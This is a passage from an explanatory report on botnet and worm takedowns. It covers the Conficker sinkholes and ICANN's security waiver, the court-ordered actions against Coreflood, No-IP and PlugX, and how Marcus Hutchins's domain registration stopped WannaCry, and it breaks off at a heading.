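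If they reasoned that way, they overlooked other criminals. A computer that had kept Conficker for years probably lacked security updates and working antivirus software. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's sinkhole records with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, and found that 15 percent of the GameOver Zeus IP addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. Some of these matches may be false, because two customers can hold the same address at different times over six weeks. When the researchers compared the records day by day, the overlap was 6 percent, which they still considered large because each infection was rare among broadband customers.

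Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that they had warned customers about Conficker, but that some ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Infections peaked at a low level on both providers' networks. The researchers credit the warnings, though a low peak could have other causes. In the Netherlands, where the two largest providers ran their own programmes to deal with infections, consumer networks' share of the country's infections fell from 72 percent in 2010 to 37 percent in 2013, because they cleaned up faster than other networks. Finland had run a notification system since 2005, and its infection rates stayed low for years.

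### The search for the authors

Microsoft's $250,000 reward seems to have gone unclaimed. In *What we've learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery*, F-Secure said it knew of no payment and considered the case unsolved.

The main arrests came in 2011, when the FBI and police in several other countries, including Ukraine, targeted a group that had made $72 million from fake antivirus software. Asghari and colleagues report that Conficker's April 2009 update had installed the group's product and that close to a million people paid between $50 and $100 for it. They think the group probably paid for each installation. If so, the people arrested may have been customers of Conficker's author, and their arrest does not establish who wrote the worm.

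Mark Bowden, a journalist who published a book about Conficker that year, told PBS that the creators were still unknown, although he suspected that the FBI knew. He returned to the subject in a 2019 *New York Times* article, which Bekker summarises. Bowden had obtained a December 2015 paper from a journal that US government agencies circulate to experts with security clearances. The paper disputed theories that Conficker was an academic exercise or a state's weapon, and argued that criminals had built it. Bowden wrote that most experts now blamed Ukrainian criminals who wanted a platform for theft, though some disagreed. The worm became "too hot to use" because it spread so widely and attracted so much attention.

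This would help to explain why the author left the A and B machines alone after April 2009. The explanation gives more weight to the alarm over Conficker than to the domain blocking, although the working group's campaign helped cause that alarm. F-Secure mentions another suspect, Peter Levashov, who pleaded guilty in 2018 to running the Kelihos botnet. Some experts see a connection between him and Conficker.

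### What an arrest would have changed

The 2011 arrests had no visible effect on the number of infected machines, which was already falling and continued to fall at a steady rate.

Catching the author could have helped clean infected machines if police had also found the secret key that signed Conficker's updates. If the law allowed it, they could then have signed a removal program and offered it from the sinkholes, and the machines running Conficker A and B would have accepted it.

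As long as criminals may hold the key, defenders have to keep them from controlling the domains. Conficker A and B together generate 182,500 domain names a year, and C generates more than 18 million. If an arrest had accounted for every copy of the key, defenders could have stopped blocking those names, but the infected machines would still have been open to other malware.

### The emergency procedure for registries

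On 1 October 2009 ICANN published the exemption procedure that grew out of the Conficker case. The *Expedited Registry Security Request* explains that registries needed assurance that ICANN would not penalise them for breaching a contract in a way that clearly helped security. This temporary exemption, called a waiver, covers a particular term of the contract. Because even a few days may be too long to wait, a registry can also act first and request the waiver afterwards.

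In August 2021 ICANN opened the procedure to registrars and renamed it the Security Response Waiver. Fessenden (2022), writing to registries on ICANN's behalf, said they had often used the procedure with police to disrupt botnets, some with hundreds of thousands of infected devices. ICANN commits to answering registrars' requests within 15 days, according to InternetNews.me. A registrar can make a request because of malicious activity severe enough to threaten the domain name system, and it can show this without knowing who is responsible.

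The waiver deals with only part of the problem Conficker C created. It applies to generic domains such as .com, but most of the registries the working group had to persuade in March 2009 ran country domains.

In June 2021 the generic registries and ICANN's working group on public safety issued joint guidance on domain generation algorithms. It describes what registries can do and how police should approach them. Murphy (2021), in *Registries unveil plan to tackle botnet abuse with mass takedowns*, reported that the guidance would let registries take generated names in advance without paying ICANN's fees.

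Dennis Tan told ICANN's March 2026 session that these arrangements might cope with small and some medium-sized threats, but that the industry still needed something ready for the next Conficker. The registries want a coordinator, possibly ICANN, to connect researchers and police with generic and country registries. They also want a single waiver to cover many registries, since each must now apply separately.

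The idea of a coordinator goes back to Conficker. In 2010 ICANN proposed a permanent emergency centre for the domain name system, but John Crain said at the session that the plan failed because it was ahead of its time. In December 2025 an ICANN report listed better coordination against generated domains as one of three priorities for new rules. By March 2026 the council that makes policy for generic domains had approved formal work on the other two, but this one was still under discussion.

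### Who keeps the names

The working group told The Rendon Group in 2010 that it would keep blocking Conficker's domains, and its sinkholes were still recording infected machines in 2014. It is less clear who pays for this today. ICANN waived its fees, but Piscitello notes that registries can bear considerable uncompensated costs when they withhold domain names. Asghari and colleagues recommended that national clean-up programmes help fund sinkholes for the long term, because internet providers cannot warn customers without the data.

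For malware in general, much of this work has passed to Shadowserver. It runs the Registrar of Last Resort, which exists to hold malicious domains, and by 2024 it had quarantined millions of them. It also runs sinkholes, gives police free technical help, and helps police and national response teams notify millions of victims a day.

The registries' proposals in March 2026 also covered custody. Tan said a few registrars now specialise in sinkholing, and suggested treating it as a function that domain operators help provide instead of as a business. Crain said the domain industry had thought mainly about cutting off communication in the Conficker years, while police and security researchers probably cared more about getting the information needed to reach victims.

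## Coreflood, No-IP and PlugX: court orders and commands to infected machines

Conficker ran only files signed with its author's secret key, so defenders who held its domains could receive messages from infected machines but could not send them a working command. Coreflood, a program that stole bank passwords, had no such check. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) attributed this to its age, since many newer botnets made infected machines verify that a command came from their controller. Whoever took over Coreflood's servers could therefore send commands to hundreds of thousands of infected computers. In April 2011 the US government took over the servers and asked a court for permission to do so.

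### Thirteen defendants without names

Coreflood first appeared in about 2002. Its operators used it to steal $241,866 from a defence contractor in Tennessee and $115,771 from a property company in Michigan, according to the computer-crime news site Krebs on Security (2011). The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* estimates that Coreflood infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade.

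On 11 April 2011 federal prosecutors in Connecticut filed a civil suit against "John Doe 1" through "John Doe 13", placeholders that American courts accept for defendants whose names the plaintiff does not know. The suit accused them of wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications. The next day the court issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can make after hearing only one side. Officials seized five control servers and took over 29 domain names.

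A defendant must still receive notice of a suit and a chance to answer it. The FBI did not know who the thirteen defendants were, but it had an email address for each. The US government's *Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) describes how officials emailed the court papers to those addresses, sent copies by courier unless they knew the postal address was false, and posted the papers on public websites. None of the defendants responded. The government argued that the judge could rule based on its sworn statements alone because nobody had disputed them. On 25 April she issued a preliminary injunction, which let the operation continue.

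### Telling the malware to stop

Taking away the servers would not have stopped the theft on its own. If Coreflood got no answer from its controller, it went on recording what people typed. The Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit, therefore ran substitute servers that did answer:

1. An infected computer sent its usual request, called a beacon, to one of the seized domains.
2. The domain now pointed to a substitute server, which checked whether the request seemed to come from the United States.
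3. If it did, the server replied with Coreflood's own command to exit, and the program stopped running. Computers abroad got no instruction.
4. Coreflood stayed on the disk and started again when the owner next restarted the computer. It then sent another beacon and received the same command.

The operators could also no longer update the program. They had been releasing new versions regularly to stay ahead of antivirus software, which could now catch up.

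Beacons from American computers fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to fewer than 100,000 on 22 April, according to eWeek's *FBI Claims Victory in Neutralizing Coreflood, But Needs Time for Total Fix* (2011). One computer could send several beacons a day, since it sent at least one each time it restarted. The government admitted that it did not know how many machines were infected, partly because it was not reading the data it would have needed to tell them apart.

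Beacons from abroad also fell, by more than 75 percent, compared with nearly 90 percent in the United States. Computers abroad never received the stop command, so something else must explain most of the decline there. The government credited the halt in Coreflood updates and its own warnings to victims, although it thought the warnings had reached fewer people overseas. Microsoft also added Coreflood that week to the removal tool it distributes with Windows updates.

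The stop command also gave owners time to respond. The FBI told one hospital network that about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers were infected. Because Coreflood had already stopped running on them, the network's staff could investigate and repair the damage without first having to stop a loss of data.

### Removal only with consent

Coreflood also had an uninstall command. Briana Neumiller, an FBI agent on the case, told the court that the command reversed some of the program's changes to Windows and left the user's files alone, and that the FBI had tested it successfully on computers infected for that purpose (*Declaration of Briana Neumiller*, 2011). Even so, the FBI used it only on computers whose owners had agreed in writing.

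Barry Greene, president of the Internet Systems Consortium, told Krebs on Security that officials "didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit". The court's order covered only the stop command. The government told the judge that it needed no order for removal because it would have the owner's consent. Officials were probably also being cautious. A stopped program runs again after a restart, but a removal that goes wrong may be hard to undo, and the infected machines included computers at three airports and about twenty hospitals and health companies.

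According to Krebs on Security (2011), by June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of 24 consenting victims, none of whom reported any harm. That is an average of nearly 800 machines each, so the method suited large organisations. The FBI had notified hundreds of victims it could identify, but it could reach most home users only through their internet providers.

The FBI then asked to switch off the substitute server, because the botnet's decline had levelled off and the server needed constant supervision. Without the server, Coreflood would start running again on any computer that still had it, but the FBI kept the domains, so the operators could not collect what the program recorded. An FBI agent testified that the botnet had shrunk by more than 95 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*. The thirteen defendants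 were still unidentified.

### No-IP: the wrong people lose their service

Taking over domains can do harm even if nobody sends a command to an infected machine. Microsoft showed this in June 2014, when it acted against Bladabindi and Jenxcus, two malware families it had detected more than 7.4 million times in a year.

The malware relied on No-IP, a legitimate service run by Vitalwerks, a company in Nevada. A camera or small website on a home connection can be hard to reach because the connection's internet address changes. No-IP gives each customer a fixed name, such as example.no-ip.org, and updates the address behind it. Criminals also used the service to stay reachable when their addresses changed.

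Microsoft wanted to cut off about 18,400 of these names. No-IP's own servers answered requests for every customer's name, such as example.no-ip.org, and a registry could redirect only the whole parent domain, no-ip.org. So to reach the malicious names through the registries, Microsoft had to take over 23 parent domains and answer requests for all the other customers' names as well. It planned to send requests for the malicious names to its sinkhole and pass the rest through.

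A federal court in Nevada approved this on 26 June without hearing from No-IP, and Microsoft took control on 30 June. According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), Microsoft had misconfigured its servers, which failed to answer the service's usual billions of queries a day. By No-IP's count, nearly 5 million names stopped working, and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. One customer wrote that he relied on the service for the cameras he used to check on his infirm mother, who lived alone. Microsoft later acknowledged outages caused by "a technical error" but gave no count of its own.

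The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calculated that 99.6 percent of the names affected had nothing to do with the malware. The true share may have been slightly higher, because No-IP told Krebs on Security (2014) that it could find only a little more than 2,000 of Microsoft's 18,400 names still active.

Microsoft returned 22 domains on 2 July and the last one the next day. It settled with Vitalwerks on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved, and the two companies agreed to disable the malicious names permanently.

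Unlike the Coreflood prosecutors, Microsoft had named suspects. Its suit listed Naser Al Mutairi and Mohamed Benabdellah, along with Vitalwerks and 500 unnamed defendants, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Takes Action Against Alleged Malware Creators, Distributors*. Courthouse News' *Microsoft Gets $750,000 in Malware Suit* reported that the judge later ordered the two men to pay $750,000. Knowing who they were didn't help No-IP's customers, because the domains belonged to Vitalwerks and Microsoft could have made the same mistake without any suspects.

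The court did not foresee the problem because it had heard only from Microsoft, which had argued for secrecy because the criminals would move elsewhere if warned. The EFF replied that this justified hiding the suit from the criminals but not from No-IP, which could have told the judge how many people used its service. According to a reader's comment at the SANS Internet Storm Center, Microsoft said in its filing that Vitalwerks "will suffer no harm", since it had no known income from free accounts. No-IP says that paying customers used the seized domains too.

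Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that security researchers had repeatedly reported abuse of No-IP's domains and that No-IP had not done enough about it. No-IP answered that Microsoft had never contacted its abuse team, and that the team would have removed the names after an email or a call. Whichever company was right, testing Microsoft's servers under No-IP's normal load would probably have revealed the fault before it affected anyone.

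### PlugX: an abandoned address for seven dollars

PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely. One version is a worm that spreads on USB drives. In March 2023 Sophos reported that every copy of this version contacted the same IP address. Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of Sekoia, a French security company, took over that address in September 2023. It cost them $7, according to The Record.

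They expected a few thousand victims, but between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacted their server every day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months. As with Conficker, the daily figure is the better guide to the number of infections.

PlugX's operators had apparently abandoned the worm, but it still accepted commands. It encrypts its messages with RC4, a cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, explain that part of the key is fixed in the worm's code, where an analyst can read it, and the server supplies the rest. Whoever runs the server therefore has the whole key. PlugX had no equivalent of Conficker's secret signing key.

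PlugX also has a built-in command, number 0x1005, that makes it delete itself. To use it, a defender waits for an infected computer to connect, then sends a single reply containing a short encrypted message with that number and the server's part of the key.

The command removes the worm from the computer but not from infected USB drives, so the owner can reinfect the computer by plugging one back in. It also cannot reach offline machines. Aimé and Meslay worked out an alternative in which the server sends a small program that also cleans any USB drives connected at the time and restores their files. SecurityWeek noted that this program would not stay on the computer, so a drive plugged in later could reinfect it. The alternative would also mean running new code on strangers' machines, whereas the deletion command was already part of the malware.

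Sekoia did not send either on its own authority. It asked national response teams and police forces to join a clean-up, and more than twenty countries responded, according to The Stack. Security Affairs reported that the Paris prosecutor opened a preliminary investigation, the French gendarmerie's cyber unit took part, and Europol passed the method to partner countries.

In the United States, the FBI tested the deletion commands and found that they did not disturb a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. The Department of Justice obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By the time the last one expired, on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*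 (2025). Because the larger figure counts addresses over sixteen months, comparing the two doesn't show what share of infected machines the FBI missed.

The owners did not know about this at the time, SecurityWeek reported. The FBI asked internet providers to tell them afterwards. In 2011, the FBI had removed Coreflood only from the computers of owners who signed a form.

By then the US government had publicly blamed China's government and a hacking group called Mustang Panda. China's government paid the group to develop this version of PlugX, according to court documents cited in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The deletion command would have worked without that finding.

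### What the courts had to be shown

US law changed between Coreflood and PlugX. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search or seizure, and a judge could usually issue one only for property in the judge's own district. In 2013, the Justice Department complained that a large botnet might require warrants in all 94 federal districts at once, which it called impossible in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024). Since 2016, one judge has been able to authorise remote searches of computers across the country if someone has damaged them without authorisation and they are in at least five districts.

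The Coreflood judge did not have this rule. The US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Preliminary Injunction* (2011) relied on an exception for "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement, such as protecting the public, and found the stop command reasonable and minimally intrusive. The court limited the operation to computers reasonably believed to be in the United States. It also barred officials from keeping or reading anything those computers sent except the address, port, date and time.

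| | Coreflood, 2011 | No-IP, 2014 | PlugX, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tool | Civil injunction | Civil restraining order | Search and seizure warrants |
| Software | It took orders through the listed servers and domains, and a substitute server could stop it | It used names under No-IP's domains | Infected computers probably held evidence or tools of a crime |
| Harm | Continuing loss of privacy and risk of fraud for the owners | Harm to Microsoft and its customers | Unauthorised damage to computers in at least five districts |
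| Defendants | Whoever ran it was probably committing fraud and interception; no names needed | Two named men, Vitalwerks and 500 unnamed people | No named suspect needed |

According to the PlugX column, a warrant of this kind is directed at property, so investigators must connect the infected computers to a crime but need not say who committed it. The warrant generally lasts only 14 days, which may be why the FBI needed nine warrants.

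The Coreflood injunction depended more on what the malware was doing. It was based on laws covering fraud and the interception of communications, and Coreflood fell under both because it stole bank passwords. Prosecutors might have found it harder to use those laws against Conficker in February 2009, when its author had not yet done much with the infected machines. A bill in Congress would have extended these injunctions to attacks that damage at least 100 computers in a year, but it did not pass.

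Courts also need a way to bind the companies that run the domain name system. The EFF objected that the No-IP order gave instructions to registries, although the federal rules let such orders bind only the parties, their agents and people actively working with them. The Coreflood injunction had dealt with this by listing registries and registrars among those "acting under" the defendants' "direction or control", but that description fits Verisign, which runs .com, poorly. The problem mattered less in practice because the registries cooperated.

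### From receiving calls to answering them

In the comments on Krebs on Security, one reader defended the Coreflood operation by arguing that the government had sent nothing uninvited, since the infected computers had requested instructions. They had, but the malware made those requests, not the computers' owners. Another reader explained the EFF's unease as a worry that the operation would set a precedent for later government commands, which might do more to a person's computer than the malware did.

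When the US Department of Justice (2017) sought an order against the Kelihos botnet, it cited Coreflood as an earlier use of the same authority. Kelihos was a peer-to-peer network, so the FBI fed the infected machines new routing information until they communicated only with its sinkhole. In 2010 Dutch police had taken a milder step against the Bredolab botnet, directing its victims to a web page that warned them of the infection. Coreflood's stop command went further, and the PlugX deletions permanently changed machines without asking their owners first.

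The best argument for deletion is that leaving the malware in place is also dangerous. Aimé and Meslay warned that anyone who controlled the PlugX address, or could intercept traffic to it, could send any command to the infected computers. Sekoia could keep others from taking over the address only by holding it indefinitely, and that would not prevent interception. Asking every owner for consent would have been slow, as the 24 consent forms in the Coreflood case suggest, and most owners of infected computers did not know they had PlugX.

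But a test on a few computers cannot cover every machine in use, and a failure in a hospital could be worse than the infection. Acting without the owners' consent is therefore easier to justify when the command already exists in the malware, does one narrow thing and has passed tests, as PlugX's deletion command had. It is harder to justify for a custom program like Sekoia's alternative, even though that program would have cleaned more. Owners also need to hear about the deletion afterwards, because it does not close whatever gap let the malware in.

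### Unnamed defendants in 2025 and 2026

Companies now bring John Doe suits too. In May 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed defendants over BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices running an open-source version of Android. In its *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York found that it had authority over the defendants because they had infected and sent commands to devices in New York. Google supported its claim of lasting harm partly by showing that the defendants were unlikely to pay damages.

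The order forbids the defendants to operate the botnet anywhere in the world, but they have little reason to obey because nobody can find them. Its practical effect therefore depends on the companies that host their servers and domains. Google may ask these companies to make their best efforts to block the traffic and disable the servers. If innocent people have material on the listed domains, the hosts are to move it to new ones and tell the owners, a protection that No-IP's customers lacked.

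In the order, the court also asks the hosts to preserve any names, postal addresses and other contact details they hold for the defendants, and give them to Google. A suit against unknown defendants can therefore help identify them. Microsoft sought early access to evidence when it sued five unnamed people on 10 June 2026 over an operation involving malware called Amadey and StealC. The court granted that request and a restraining order the next day, and an injunction on 7 July. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a public web page, served as formal notice to the defendants and gave them 21 days to reply.

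## WannaCry: one domain registration that stopped a worm

WannaCry stopped if a web server at one particular domain replied at all, whereas Coreflood and PlugX stopped when a server sent them the right command. Nobody owned WannaCry's domain on the morning of 12 May 2017, so Marcus Hutchins needed no court order, secret key or help from a registry. He bought the name for $10.69, or £8.50 according to TechCentral, and pointed it at a sinkhole to track infections. He learned some hours later that he had also stopped the worm.

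### Friday 12 May 2017

WannaCry spread through a flaw in the way Windows computers share files over a network. Microsoft published a fix on 14 March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, a tool that exploited the flaw and reportedly came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). WannaCry's author combined EternalBlue with a program that encrypted files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin.

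England's National Health Service (NHS) was among the victims. Two official reviews, Smart's *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018) and the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), describe in detail what happened there that day. Salim Neino, who ran Kryptos Logic, the security company that employed Hutchins, put the time of the registration at about 10 a.m. on the American east coast in his *Prepared Testimony* to the US Congress (2017). The times below are British.

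| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 a.m. | Computers start looking up the unregistered domain |
| Late morning | The first NHS trusts, which run hospitals and ambulances, report problems |
| Just after 1 p.m. | NHS Digital alerts the health department after reports from four trusts |
| About 2:30 p.m. | Hutchins, on a week off, gets home from lunch and sees the reports |
| About 3 p.m. | Hutchins registers the domain |
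| 4 p.m. | With 16 trusts reporting attacks, NHS England declares a major incident |
| 6:23 p.m. | Hutchins asks a colleague to check the worm's code |
| Within about an hour | They establish that the registration has stopped the worm |

The kill switch domain had been working since the afternoon, but Hutchins and his colleagues did not understand what they had done until the evening. According to both reviews, a researcher activated the kill switch in the evening.

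Hutchins got a copy of WannaCry from another researcher and ran it on a test machine. He saw it contact an unregistered domain and bought the name at once. While he waited for the registration to take effect, he ran the copy again. It encrypted some dummy files, then began contacting random internet addresses on port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing. This suggested to him that it was a worm.

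Seconds after the domain went live, an analyst at Talos, a security research group, asked Hutchins for the same file and could not get it to do anything. According to MalwareTech, neither of them knew why. Hutchins had no time to investigate because his sinkhole was close to its maximum load. A large botnet he had sinkholed the week before was using up the bandwidth.

In the evening Hutchins wanted to know whether the worm would switch to new domains, as Conficker did, so that he could register those too. Jamie Hankins, who worked on the code with him, told TechCrunch in 2019 that they needed 45 minutes to understand a fragment that was "not complicated", because a mistake could have made things worse. Meanwhile, Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint had posted on Twitter that the worm no longer ran now that someone had registered the domain. Hutchins confirmed this with two tests.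 The worm did nothing when the test machine could reach the domain, but encrypted the machine after he changed a file on it to block that connection.

### What the check did

Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry: End of Year Retrospective* (2017) reconstructs the code that ran on each new victim. Together with the worm's other parts, it worked like this:

1. An infected computer used EternalBlue to break into another one and install DoublePulsar, a hidden back door. Through the back door it ran WannaCry's first program on the new machine.
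2. That program requested a web page from a single fixed domain, whose name was 41 apparently random characters followed by .com.
3. If the request succeeded, the program exited. It did not read the page.
4. If the request failed, the program installed itself as a Windows service, which starts again whenever the computer does. It then searched for more machines to attack and unpacked the program that encrypted files.

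The second step needed both a successful lookup and a working web server, so someone had to register the domain, connect it to a server and keep that server running for as long as the worm survived. Reserving the domain, as registries had done with Conficker's, would not have worked, because the request would still have failed.

The worm also checked the domain after breaking into a computer, so each genuine request to the sinkhole came from a machine whose owner still needed to install Microsoft's fix.

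### Which computers it protected

The registration protected computers that the worm attacked after the domain went live, if they could reach it. It did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted. Their owners could restore them from a backup, pay the ransom, or live without them, according to the Associated Press's *An alert researcher, cooperation helped stem cyberattack* (2017). Paying was a poor choice because the attackers provided no working way to decrypt the files.

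The worm repeated the check whenever an infected computer restarted, so a restart stopped it from spreading further. A computer that stayed on could keep attacking others for up to 24 hours, the limit the author had set for each round of scanning.

In many organisations, computers reach the web only through a proxy, a server that passes requests on. WannaCry tried to connect directly, so on these networks its request to the kill-switch domain failed even though the domain was live. Stevens (2017), in *Quickpost*, ran the worm behind a proxy the day after the outbreak, and it infected the machine. He reported that a version he altered to use the proxy reached the domain and did not infect the machine.

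The SANS Internet Storm Center advised administrators to make the domain reachable without a proxy or, if they could not, to set their own name servers to direct requests for it to an internal website. The worm did not read the page, so any organisation could run its own kill switch on any web server.

Disconnecting from the internet carried a similar risk. The National Audit Office reports that some trusts cut themselves off from the NHS's national network as a precaution. That kept the worm out of a clean network. But if the worm was already inside, and the computers had no other route to the internet, its check would have failed and it would have encrypted their files. The National Audit Office does not report that any trust lost files this way.

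### Why blocking the domain made things worse

Security teams normally block the domains that malware contacts. DomainTools' *WannaCry: The Exception That Proves The Rule* (2017) describes this worm as an exception, because blocking its domain let the encryption go ahead.

Two weeks after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic said in *WannaCry: Two Weeks and 16 Million Averted Ransoms Later* (2017) that some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the domain for a time. The mistake was easy to make, because a list of the domains WannaCry contacts doesn't show that contacting this one stops the worm.

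TechCrunch reports that law enforcement seized two of the researchers' servers from a data centre in France, amid confusion over whether the domain was spreading the worm. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre made sure from the start that nobody mistook the sinkhole for a criminal's server. Two years later, Cloudflare was hosting the domain and still received a handful of requests a year to take it down.

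### Why WannaCry contained the check

WannaCry's author has never explained the check. Some analysts, including the security company NVISO (2017), thought it was a deliberate off switch that the author could have used if the worm spread too far. NVISO noted that the attackers had not registered the domain. The code fits this reading, since the check came first and a successful request ended the program cleanly. But a switch that a stranger could operate would have been of little use to the author, who could have protected a stop command with a signature, as Conficker's author did with that worm's updates.

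Hutchins came to think the check was a botched attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every request, even one for a domain that does not exist. If an unregistered domain replies, the malware is probably in such a sandbox, and it can exit to hide what it does. Another program, Necurs, looked up five random domains and exited if they all returned the same address.

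WannaCry's version of the sandbox test was flawed because it used the same domain name on every computer. Once Hutchins registered that name, the test wrongly identified every computer on the internet as a sandbox. Registering a domain could not have stopped Necurs everywhere, because its names were random.

Neino told Congress that the check looked like a way to avoid detection. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 report for Sophos, Mackenzie also considered this more likely than an off switch. Grooten found neither explanation satisfactory, since better methods existed for either purpose and security researchers register such domains so routinely that the worm's author should have expected to lose this one quickly.

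The sandbox theory has the stronger support, because other malware had used the technique and because it explains why the author left the name unregistered. Grooten's objection assumes a competent author, but a careless one could have overlooked the danger. The defenders did not need to know why the check was there, because they knew from Hutchins's two tests what it did.

### Keeping the server running

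The kill switch now gave attackers a single target, the domain's server. If that server failed, WannaCry would again encrypt the files of each new machine it entered. On the morning of Saturday 13 May, Mirai, a botnet of hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices, began flooding the domain with junk traffic. Mirai had knocked several well-known websites offline the previous year.

Hutchins and Hankins had been publicly tracking Mirai, and Hankins thought its operators resented this. The attackers may have wanted to hurt the researchers rather than help WannaCry, but a successful attack would have helped the worm anyway. The researchers' servers, rented from Amazon, automatically increased in number to absorb the traffic. More floods followed, and Kryptos Logic also credited OVH, a French hosting company, with withstanding one of them.

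By then Hutchins had been awake for more than 30 hours. Several companies offered to take over the domain, but the researchers did not know whom to trust. Hutchins also feared that a handover would make it harder to warn victims, because the FBI, Shadowserver and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre were using the sinkhole's records to identify and notify organisations the worm had entered.

"It was a week of just pure dread every time a server went down," Hutchins told TechCrunch. He and Hankins eventually approached people they knew at Cloudflare, which protects websites against floods of traffic. The company took over free of charge shortly after midnight on 16 May, while Hankins kept control of the domain.

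In June 2019, a network fault outside Cloudflare's control cut off some of its customers for several hours. Hankins said that WannaCry tried to run 220,000 times during the fault and that the kill switch was unaffected. TechCrunch reported the following month that the kill switch had not gone down in two years.

### New domains and versions without a working switch

Anyone with a copy of WannaCry could change the domain or remove the check. The first altered versions appeared within two days, and some still contained a domain that defenders could register. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, registered the first new domain on Sunday 14 May. In *WannaCry — New Variants Detected!* (2017), he reported that this had stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading the new version. On 15 May, Check Point Research announced in *WannaCry – New Kill-Switch, New Sinkhole* (2017) that it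 had registered another domain, which machines were contacting about once a second.

The new versions of WannaCry looked like the work of people who had the compiled program but not its source code. NVISO found a domain in one of them that differed from the original by two letters. Kryptos Logic thought someone with basic skills had edited the file, and wondered why anyone who wanted to do damage would leave a domain check in it.

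A version with no working check also turned up on 14 May, when someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Suiche found that the archive holding its encryption program was corrupt, so it could spread but could not encrypt anything. At the time, researchers had not seen it infecting real victims. DomainTools nevertheless wrote on 17 May that a version without the switch was encrypting files worldwide.

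Later evidence suggests otherwise. Between October and December 2018, Sophos's software blocked WannaCry 5.1 million times on its customers' computers. Mackenzie found 12,481 different versions of the file among these detections. Only 40 were of the original, few enough that they could have come from people testing it.

Sophos obtained 2,725 of the versions, which made up 97.8 percent of the detections. Someone had disabled the kill switch in every one. In about half, the domain was missing or altered, while the rest ignored the result of the check. All 2,725 also had a corrupt archive. When Mackenzie ran a selection of them, including the ten most common, none encrypted any files. The most common version, with 29 percent of detections, was the one uploaded on 14 May 2017.

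These findings cannot rule out that a fully working version without the switch spread briefly in 2017, but they help explain why the harmless versions lasted. The original stopped wherever it could reach the domain. If a version encrypted files, the owner would have noticed and cleaned the computer, but one that only copied itself could stay for years without anyone complaining.

Mackenzie adds that the broken versions gave some accidental protection, because the original skips a computer that already has WannaCry. Kryptos Logic instead read the code as attacking vulnerable machines whether or not the worm had already infected them. Either way, a computer with a broken copy still lacked Microsoft's fix and was open to other attacks.

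Sophos counted another 4.3 million detections in August 2019. Mackenzie warns that such totals depend partly on how many customers Sophos has, so they are a poor guide to whether infections were rising.

### What attribution added

The first public evidence about the author came within days. The security researcher Neel Mehta pointed out that a February 2017 version of WannaCry shared a function with Contopee, a program associated with the Lazarus group. Researchers had linked that group to North Korea and blamed it for the 2014 attack on Sony. The function disguised the malware's traffic by imitating the opening message of a secure web connection. It chose encryption methods at random from a list of 75, but the program never used them.

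Kryptos Logic found the match interesting because the function was so specialised that two programmers were unlikely to have taken it from a public library. But it was simple enough for an outsider to copy from Contopee. A month later, at the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity* (2017), a congressman asked Neino twice whether North Korea was responsible. Neino declined to give an opinion, saying he was not an expert in intelligence.

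Governments took longer to reach a public conclusion:

- In June 2017 the NSA said with "moderate" confidence that North Korea was responsible, according to Kryptos Logic.
- In late October Ben Wallace, Britain's security minister, said the government was "as sure as possible" that it was North Korea.
- On 19 December the US government formally blamed North Korea. Reuters headlines listed by Fortune show that the White House had begun to say so the day before.
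- On 6 September 2018 US prosecutors charged a man named Park Jin Hyok, according to Adaptive Security.

The formal American statement came seven months after Hutchins registered the domain, and the charges almost sixteen months after. The statement and charges gave governments a state to condemn and prosecutors a named defendant, and changed how people understood the attack, which had looked like ordinary extortion.

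None of this would have changed the technical response in May. The domain check would have worked the same way whoever wrote the worm, and hospitals would have needed the same fix from Microsoft. If police had found the author that weekend, they might have prevented new versions or recovered a way to decrypt files. But Western police could hardly have arrested someone protected by the North Korean government, even if they had learned the name immediately.

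Neino complained to Congress that the media had concentrated on "who did it?" when organisations needed to know what to do. Reporters also tracked down Hutchins, the man who had stopped the worm. That weekend they published his name and photograph and camped outside his home while he was still defending the server.

In August 2017 US authorities arrested Hutchins on charges of creating other malware when he was younger, and he later pleaded guilty. After the arrest, some people suggested that he had put the kill switch into WannaCry himself to become a hero. Grooten, who knew him, replied that registering such a domain was routine and that Hutchins had simply been the first to do it.

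### How much the switch prevented

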